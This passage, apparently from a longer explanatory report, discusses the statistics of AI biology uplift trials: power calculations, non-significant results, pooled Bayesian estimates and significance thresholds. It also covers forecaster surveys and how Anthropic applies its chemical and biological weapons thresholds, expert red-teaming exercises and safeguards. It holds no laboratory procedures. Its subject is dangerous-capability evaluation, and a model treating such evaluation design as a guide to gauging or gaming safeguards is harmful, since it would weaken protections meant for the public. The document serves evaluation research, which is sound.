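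These figures are based on the simplifying assumptions that all beginners are equally able and that each step is independent of the others. If half the beginners passed each step 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, 60% would still pass the first step, but about 17% would finish instead of 8%. Nearly all the finishers would come from the more able half. Success in the Active Site trial was similarly concentrated in a few people.

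### How Active Site chose its sample size

Power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80% or 90%. To work out how many people they need, they first have to guess the success rates. The Active Site team based its guesses for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* on pilot simulations.

| Task | Expected, control arm | Expected, AI arm | Observed, control arm | Observed, AI arm |
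|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Multiplying the expected rates for the three tasks gives 13% for the control arm and 31% for the AI arm. The researchers used higher figures for the full sequence because they assumed people who succeeded at cell culture would be more likely to succeed at virus production.

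The number of people needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates in the control and AI arms. The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% threshold in a one-sided test, and the 1.282 to 90% power. With rates of 0.188 and 0.404, the formula gives about 72 people. A slightly more exact version gives 75, the number the researchers settled on. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

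The guess for cell culture was close for the control arm, but the guesses for cloning and virus production were far too high. The researchers also expected AI to help most with cloning, but the AI arm did slightly worse there than the control arm.

Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The last column below gives the result of applying Active Site's method to each pair of median forecasts.

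| Source of the expected rates | Control arm | AI arm | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's simulations | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | about 120 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | about 280 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | about 390 |

The superforecasters' predictions were closest to the observed rates, and a team relying on them would have planned a trial nearly four times as large. The virologists predicted the highest success rates but the smallest relative benefit from AI, which would have required the largest trial.

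After the trial, the researchers recalculated its power using the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6%. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would have meant a success rate of 12.3% in the treatment arm, and about a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, an odds ratio of 2.9. The power to detect an effect of about that size therefore fell from 90% to roughly 73%, mainly because so few people succeeded.

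Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote in a post for METR that the result is informative partly because it helped establish a baseline for novices, which had been a major point of disagreement. The baseline should also help researchers plan the next trial. At a baseline of 6.6%, they would need roughly 90 people per arm for 90% power to detect a gain of 15 percentage points, but about 440 per arm to detect a doubling of the odds.

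### What a non-significant result leaves open

A small study may find no significant difference even when there is a real effect, because the effect can be hard to distinguish from luck. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the assumption of no effect, but never for it. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* adds that many nonsignificant effects would very likely have been significant with a larger sample.

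The p-value for completing all three core tasks was 0.76. If AI made no difference, the AI arm would do at least this well compared with the control arm in about 76% of such trials. This does not mean there is a 76% chance that AI has no effect, because the calculation assumes no effect from the start.

The AI arm's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the control arm's, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The data count strongly against the 21.6-point gain that the researchers had planned for and the 15-point gain implied by the median forecasts. But because only 6.6% of people succeeded without AI, a small gain in percentage points could still be a large proportional one. The data do not rule out a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a gain of just under six points.

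Researchers who want to show that an effect is negligible can use an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests considering such tests when researchers expect little or no effect.

The choice of margin matters a lot when success is rare. The Active Site result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of ten percentage points, since the whole interval lies between −10 and +10, but would fail with a margin of five. Under the ten-point margin, a rise from 6.6% to 16% would count as unimportant, even though it would more than double the number of successful novices.

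### Pooling the five tasks

Only nine people completed the full sequence, so the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks, which gave them 279 successes to analyze.

The simplest way to combine the results of the five tasks is to add them up. The AI arm had 150 successes in 385 possible results and the control arm had 129 in 380, so the AI arm's success rate was about 1.15 times the control arm's. But 122 of the 279 successes were in micropipetting, the warm-up task. About 78% of the control arm succeeded at it, so even if everyone in the AI arm had succeeded, their success rate on that task would have been less than a third higher. Adding up the results also treats five results from one person as if they came from five different people.

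The researchers used a Bayesian model, which starts with a broad range of possible effects and narrows it using the data. The model gives each task its own difficulty and AI effect, but pulls the five effect estimates towards a shared average. Estimates for tasks with few successes depend more on data from the other tasks, so they move further towards that average. The model also estimates each participant's general skill, so one very able person doesn't count as several separate pieces of evidence.

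For a "typical" task of this kind, the model estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range and an 85.5% probability of being above 1. That leaves about one chance in seven that AI makes no difference or lowers the success rate.

The figure of 1.42 is for a single task, not for completing the whole sequence. For the three core tasks together, the model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, while the observed ratio was 0.79. The model's estimate is higher because it also uses results on individual tasks, where the AI arm did better, instead of relying only on the nine participants who finished all three.

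Combining results across tasks is reasonable if the tasks have enough in common. The statistical model assumes that the effect of AI on micropipetting or cell culture is evidence about its effect on cloning, and that a new task would resemble these five. Five tasks are few for judging how much the effect varies. The results are also linked, since help with cell culture may have raised success at virus production too.

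The researchers labelled the pooled analysis as post hoc, meaning that they chose it after seeing the results. This makes it weaker evidence, because there are usually several sensible ways to analyse the same data. If a team could choose among five independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one would look positive by luck is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Even honest researchers may then choose that analysis because they find a clear result more convincing.

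Active Site's team fitted four versions of the model and chose the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting. The other versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one version of the model, but the team still decided to pool after the main comparison had proved uninformative. The estimate of 1.42 is best treated as a plausible effect size for a later trial to test.

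### A stricter threshold or a fuller description

Researchers disagree about whether uplift studies should aim for stronger statistical proof. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new causal claims about AI. Its reasons are that the field is young, early studies set precedents, researchers can analyse their data in many ways, and companies and governments may act on the results. It allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for pre-registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

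*Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) proposed the 0.005 threshold for claims of new discoveries in general. If AI had a real effect in 100 of 1,000 trials, researchers with 80% power would detect 80 of those effects. At a threshold of 0.05, about 45 of the other 900 trials would give false positives, so 36% of all positive results would be wrong. At 0.005, only four or five would, and about 5% of positive results would be wrong.

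Center for Open Science's *We should redefine statistical significance* estimates that trials must be about 70% larger to keep the same power under the stricter threshold. Active Site's original plan would have needed about 130 people per arm instead of 75. If researchers adopted the threshold without recruiting more people, they would detect about 50 of the 100 real effects in the example instead of 80.

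The guidelines also advise planning for an effect size of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no better estimate. At a significance threshold of 0.005, a study would need roughly 170 to 300 people per arm to detect an effect of that size with 80% power. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discuss had 110 participants in total.

Other statisticians object to fixed thresholds. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) proposes treating the p-value as a continuous measure and as one piece of evidence among many. The guidelines are partly consistent with this proposal, since they recommend that researchers report exact p-values and describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong". A review of the debate, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), finds a limited consensus that thresholds can be useful for decisions if researchers justify them, but that continuous measures are better for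 describing evidence.

A strict threshold for concluding that AI helps reduces the risk of finding uplift where there is none, but it increases the risk of missing real uplift unless the trial is also larger. This makes it a poor fit for a company checking whether a model is dangerous, which also needs to avoid wrongly concluding that the model doesn't help.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos researchers reject statistical proof as a goal for these studies, partly because people vary so much, success is hard to measure, and nobody currently uses uplift studies to make a single yes-or-no decision. They prefer a detailed record of how AI changes what people do, which could show where safeguards would help.

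The researchers offer a rule of thumb for sample size, based on how persistent a malicious user might be. If such a person had a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the AI group should have about 100 people, so that the study could detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. This rule is shaky because even with 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is only 63%, and because 100 people trying once are different from one person trying 100 times and learning from each failure. The researchers acknowledge that no size is objectively best and that, other things being equal, larger studies are better.

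The two approaches lead to different readings of a ten-person study such as the Los Alamos pilot. Even if all five people with AI succeeded and all five without it failed, a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.008, which misses the 0.005 threshold. If AI raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, a one-sided test at the usual 0.05 threshold would detect the improvement only about 14% of the time. By the guidelines' standards, such a study can be a proof of concept but can't establish that AI caused an improvement.

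The same ten people give the Los Alamos researchers useful evidence about where novices get stuck and how AI misleads them. The guidelines also recommend recording conversations and interviewing participants to learn why an effect occurs. The researchers who ran the pilot describe their results only as consistent with uplift and say that measuring the size of the uplift would take more participants.

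A study of ten people can show that a problem can happen, because one clear case is enough. It can't show how common the problem is, and it may miss a rare one altogether. If an AI gives a certain kind of harmful advice to one user in 20, a study with five AI users has only a 23% chance of including at least one case, compared with 98% for a study with 77.

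## From a trial result to an estimate of capability or risk

An uplift trial measures how much particular models helped particular people with particular tasks. Companies and governments usually want to know something broader, such as how capable a model is or how likely it is to contribute to a disaster. The table sets out the reasoning needed to get from the Active Site trial's result to a claim about risk.

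| Claim | What has to be true for the claim to follow |
|---|---|
| AI access made no clear difference to how many participants completed the core tasks | The two arms were comparable, and the control arm got little or no help from AI |
| Mid-2025 models could give novices only limited help with this kind of work | The trial was large enough to detect more help, participants got most of the help the models could give, and the tasks represent the work |
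| Those models would have given limited help to untrained people who meant harm | Such people resemble the participants in ability, persistence and resources |
| Those models added little to the risk of a disaster | AI doesn't raise the risk in other ways, for example by helping experts |

The trial provides good evidence only for the claim in the top row. Even the next claim is uncertain, because too few people finished for the data to rule out a doubling of the odds of success.

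Risk also depends on things that no uplift trial measures. Suppose a town has 100 burglaries a year, 20 by people who pick locks and 80 by people who break windows. If nothing else changed, an AI that made lock-pickers five times as likely to succeed would raise the total to 180, an increase of only 80%. The total would rise more if news of the AI attracted new burglars, and less if people bought better locks.

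### Why a trial may understate what an AI can do

A trial's result depends on how well the participants use a model as well as on the model itself. In the METR post about the Active Site trial, Luca Righetti argues that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well. Other developers can also take months to build tools that make a model more useful. A trial that begins soon after a model's release would miss both kinds of improvement.

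Newer models also handle badly worded questions much better, so we can't treat the trial's result as an upper limit on what novices could do with the models available at the end of 2026.

Researchers also have to limit which methods participants can try, because testing every way to reach a goal would be unmanageable. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift with one method doesn't rule out uplift with others. For example, an AI that doesn't help beginners bake sourdough may still help them make flatbread.

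An average result can miss the effects that matter most for safety. Paskov and colleagues point out that trials usually estimate average effects, while decisions in this field often depend on rare or hostile behaviour. An AI that helped only the most able 1 in 500 novices would barely change the average, and a trial with 77 people in the AI arm would have about a 14% chance of including at least one of them. Researchers also can't recruit real attackers, so they have to study students or professionals with different motives instead.

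### Why a trial may overstate what people could do elsewhere

Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, set each task separately and paid participants by the hour, which gave them a reason to keep coming. Someone working alone would have none of these advantages, so the success rates in both arms were probably higher than they would be outside the trial.

It is less clear whether these conditions also exaggerated the uplift. Suppose researchers give every beginner a healthy sourdough starter. More people in both groups will bake a good loaf, but the AI group can no longer benefit from advice on making a starter, so the gap between the groups may shrink. Supplying a laboratory likewise removes a difficulty that an AI might or might not have helped people overcome.

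Other conditions made the work harder than it might be outside the trial. Participants worked alone and couldn't post questions on forums, and they had to stop after eight weeks. They were also paid by the hour, which doesn't motivate people as much as a strong personal goal does. According to METR's post, nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate the real effect of AI on biology.

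The same difficulty arises in other fields. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a major challenge was making the study's computer systems realistic enough, because uplift measured on unrealistic systems would matter little.

### Regular trials as a check on benchmarks

Righetti's post, published in February 2026, argues for running large trials regularly. Companies used to be able to cite low scores on biology benchmarks as evidence that a model wasn't dangerous. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, and a score that high can't be used as evidence of safety.

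Trials take too long to replace benchmarks. According to METR, companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. The laboratory sessions alone in the Active Site trial took eight weeks. The twice-yearly trials that Righetti proposes would therefore supplement benchmarks by showing what the scores mean in practice.

Suppose that novices gained nothing measurable from a model that scored 40% on a benchmark, and 15 percentage points from one that scored 70%. A company whose new model scored 68% would then have reason to expect substantial uplift. A single trial can't reveal such a pattern, which is a good argument for repeating trials. But benchmark scores would no longer help predict uplift once every new model scored close to 100%, because the scores would be too similar to distinguish the models.

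If each trial cost $1.9 million, as Active Site's did, running two a year would cost $3.8 million. Righetti suggests that AI companies could share the expense or government AI institutes could run the trials. Benchmarks are cheaper to repeat, but models now overtake experts on most of them within months, so developers have to keep paying for new ones.

Getting results quickly may be harder. Active Site's trial ran in the summer of 2025, and the results came out the following February. At that pace, even if trials were run twice a year, their results would be for models that were several months old. Righetti expects later trials to need less preparation, since researchers have learned a lot about running them, and raises the possibility of a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear.

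Righetti limits the proposal to releases that companies can at least partly reverse. If a trial shows that a model is more helpful than expected, a company can tighten the safeguards if the model runs on its own servers, but not if people have already downloaded it. The proposal also fails if the danger would be intolerable in the months between trials.

Companies would also need safeguards ready before a trial showed they were necessary. METR's post estimates that recent filters for dangerous requests took teams of engineers months to develop. Using the filters early would give companies time to find weaknesses and to reduce how many harmless scientific questions the filters block.

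Even a regular series of trials would be only part of the evidence. Righetti calls trials perhaps "first among equals" and notes that Active Site's trial directly addressed a single concern, whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. He also recommends recording predictions before the results are known, as the Active Site team did with help from the Forecasting Research Institute.

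### What forecasters concluded about risk

The institute's survey shows that informed people can interpret the same evidence differently. Parry and colleagues collected predictions from 77 forecasters, and the medians were 12% for the control arm and 27% for the AI arm, well above the actual 6.6% and 5.2%.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, at least 200 times as high.

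Three months later, 65 of the forecasters took a second survey. After learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose predictions about the trial had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

A small change is reasonable because so few participants finished the trial and the models were already out of date. The forecasters expected AI to become more helpful, but slowly. Their median prediction for the AI arm's success rate was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than most forecasters expected.

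The survey also asked how the risk would change if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found higher success rates.

| Success rate in the imagined trial | Median estimate of outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold increase in success therefore slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. As with the burglaries, better skills affect only some of the ways the harm can happen. A laboratory accident, for instance, doesn't require a novice to have learned anything. But the forecasters may have taken success by novices as a sign that AI would help experts too, so the table doesn't isolate the risk that novices pose.

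All these percentages are judgements about risk. The trial measured how many people completed certain laboratory tasks, but the forecasters had to rely on their own beliefs about how many people would attempt something harmful, what other obstacles they would face and how well governments would respond.

Events in 2028 will not show which forecasters were right, because a person who puts the risk at 0.3% and one who puts it at 0.003% both think an outbreak is unlikely. Someone who predicted the trial's results well may still be poor at predicting outbreaks. The estimates were much closer together in the second survey, which the researchers interpret as growing consensus. However, the forecasters had by then seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so some may have moved towards the majority.

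### How Anthropic uses uplift results

AI companies have to make decisions despite this uncertainty. Several have published safety frameworks that set out which capabilities would lead them to add safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

#### Thresholds without numbers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The known-weapons threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain existing kinds of weapons and use them. The novel-weapons threshold covers models that can take the place of scarce experts when well-resourced teams develop new weapons, for example a team with millions of dollars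 and recent PhDs from leading universities.

Neither threshold specifies a success rate, a risk ratio or any other amount of uplift. Anthropic says it can't yet describe in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. A reader therefore can't work out from a trial result what the company should do under the policy.

The policy is more specific about the baseline for a new model. For novel weapons, it gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This avoids the "boiling frog" problem, in which each model adds only a little to the one before. But a control arm with only today's internet doesn't reproduce that world, since people using the models of 2023 might do better or worse than people with no AI.

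#### From a precaution to a standard practice

Anthropic strengthened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model had been better than earlier ones at advising novices in internal tests. Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people who have basic scientific training. It called the decision to strengthen safeguards "precautionary and provisional" (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

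Anthropic added safeguards because it couldn't show that the effect was small enough, which reverses the usual burden of proof. By that standard, a trial that finds no significant uplift is reassuring only if it is also precise enough to rule out a dangerous amount.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has crossed the known-weapons threshold. As with earlier models, the company assumed that this one had crossed it and kept the corresponding protections, including conversation filters and security against model theft.

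#### Who took part in the latest tests

For the novel-weapons threshold, the company relied largely on experts, who worked with the model on harmful scenarios and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Nobody has yet given one of the company's models a 4.

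These ratings are only estimates of uplift, and the chemists' disagreement shows how much the result can depend on which few people a company asks.

In another exercise, five teams of PhD biologists and specialists in using language models had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best general team beat one expert team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

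Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, mainly because it produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company still applied the wider restrictions on biology it had chosen for Mythos 5, so in this case the safeguards didn't depend on exactly where it set the threshold.

The system card's numerical markers apply to automated tests of the model working alone. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. The company treats these scores as evidence that the model may have crossed the known-weapons threshold, not as proof that it has.

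#### When the wording changes

A company can also reach a different conclusion because it has rewritten the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic (2026) dates the revision to 26 May and says it was meant to track the threat of concern more closely.

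In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the new threshold, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. Anthropic believed that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, which might have been enough to cross the threshold under the old wording. The revised threshold may well describe the danger better, but a model also has to do more to cross it.

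Outside critics want the decision to be easier to check. In November 2026, Anthropic again concluded that its latest model, Mythos 5.2, hadn't crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed the company's conclusion. In two exercises with 16 participants each, 13 and 14 people said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. People can therefore get a great deal of help from a model and still produce a plan that probably wouldn't work, so a model could cross a threshold for uplift without crossing one for success.

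*Review of the CB Risk Determination* calls for independent risk assessments and larger evaluations with people. Larger evaluations would reduce the influence of individual participants, but the company would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

These decisions affect ordinary users. According to Anthropic, everyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial research can apply for the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Such safeguards can also block harmless work. Constantin reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on an earlier Fable model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring sensitive work in fields such as virology (*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

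### Should trials test novices or experts?

Some critics of novice trials think researchers are studying the wrong people. Experts know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so they will probably benefit from a new capability before novices do. By the time untrained people can complete a difficult procedure with AI, people with more training may have been using similar models for years to overcome their own difficulties. A company that waited for clear uplift among novices would then act too late.

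Two past attacks lend this objection some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out a nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. US investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

Anthropic's tests also suggest that expertise helps people use AI. Anthropic reports that experts who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while other users carried them forward. But in the crop exercise, general biologists did nearly as well as specialists. AI may therefore give experts an early advantage and later make having the right speciality less important.

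One reply to the critics is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill large numbers of people if they could, and a country of 300 million people has 200,000 biologists with doctorates. We would expect about 300 such people in the whole population but only 0.2 among the biologists. For the biologists to pose as much risk as everyone else, a biologist who made an attempt would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as anyone else who did.

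A difference that large is possible if novices have almost no chance of succeeding. If one novice in 10,000 succeeded, the biologists would need a success rate of about 15%. The calculation also makes two assumptions that nobody has good evidence for: that dangerous intentions are equally common in both groups, and that an expert's attack would do no more harm than a novice's.

Experts may also gain less because they already know how to do much of the work. The largest benefit might go to people who have some scientific training but lack a particular skill or piece of knowledge. Many of Active Site's "novices" were science undergraduates in this group.

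Trials with experts and trials with novices are useful for different decisions. Uplift among experts could give an earlier warning, while uplift among novices would show that many more people might soon be able to do the work. A company that tests only one group may miss either the early warning or the growth in the number of capable people.

There are fewer expert trials partly because they are harder to run. In a post for METR, Righetti points out that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure. Such studies also need closer supervision if the research could be misused. Righetti wants researchers to start testing possible designs now.

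Experts also differ greatly from one another. A biologist three years out of a doctorate and one with twenty years' experience might take very different amounts of time on the same task, which makes a small difference between two arms hard to detect. Researchers could instead have each expert do two equally difficult tasks, one with AI and one without, much as ten of the novices alternated in the trial on computer-based biology tests.

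Neither the Active Site trial nor the Los Alamos pilot tested experts in the lab. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested experts mainly through written work and ratings, which don't show whether AI would help a trained biologist complete a procedure they had previously failed to complete.
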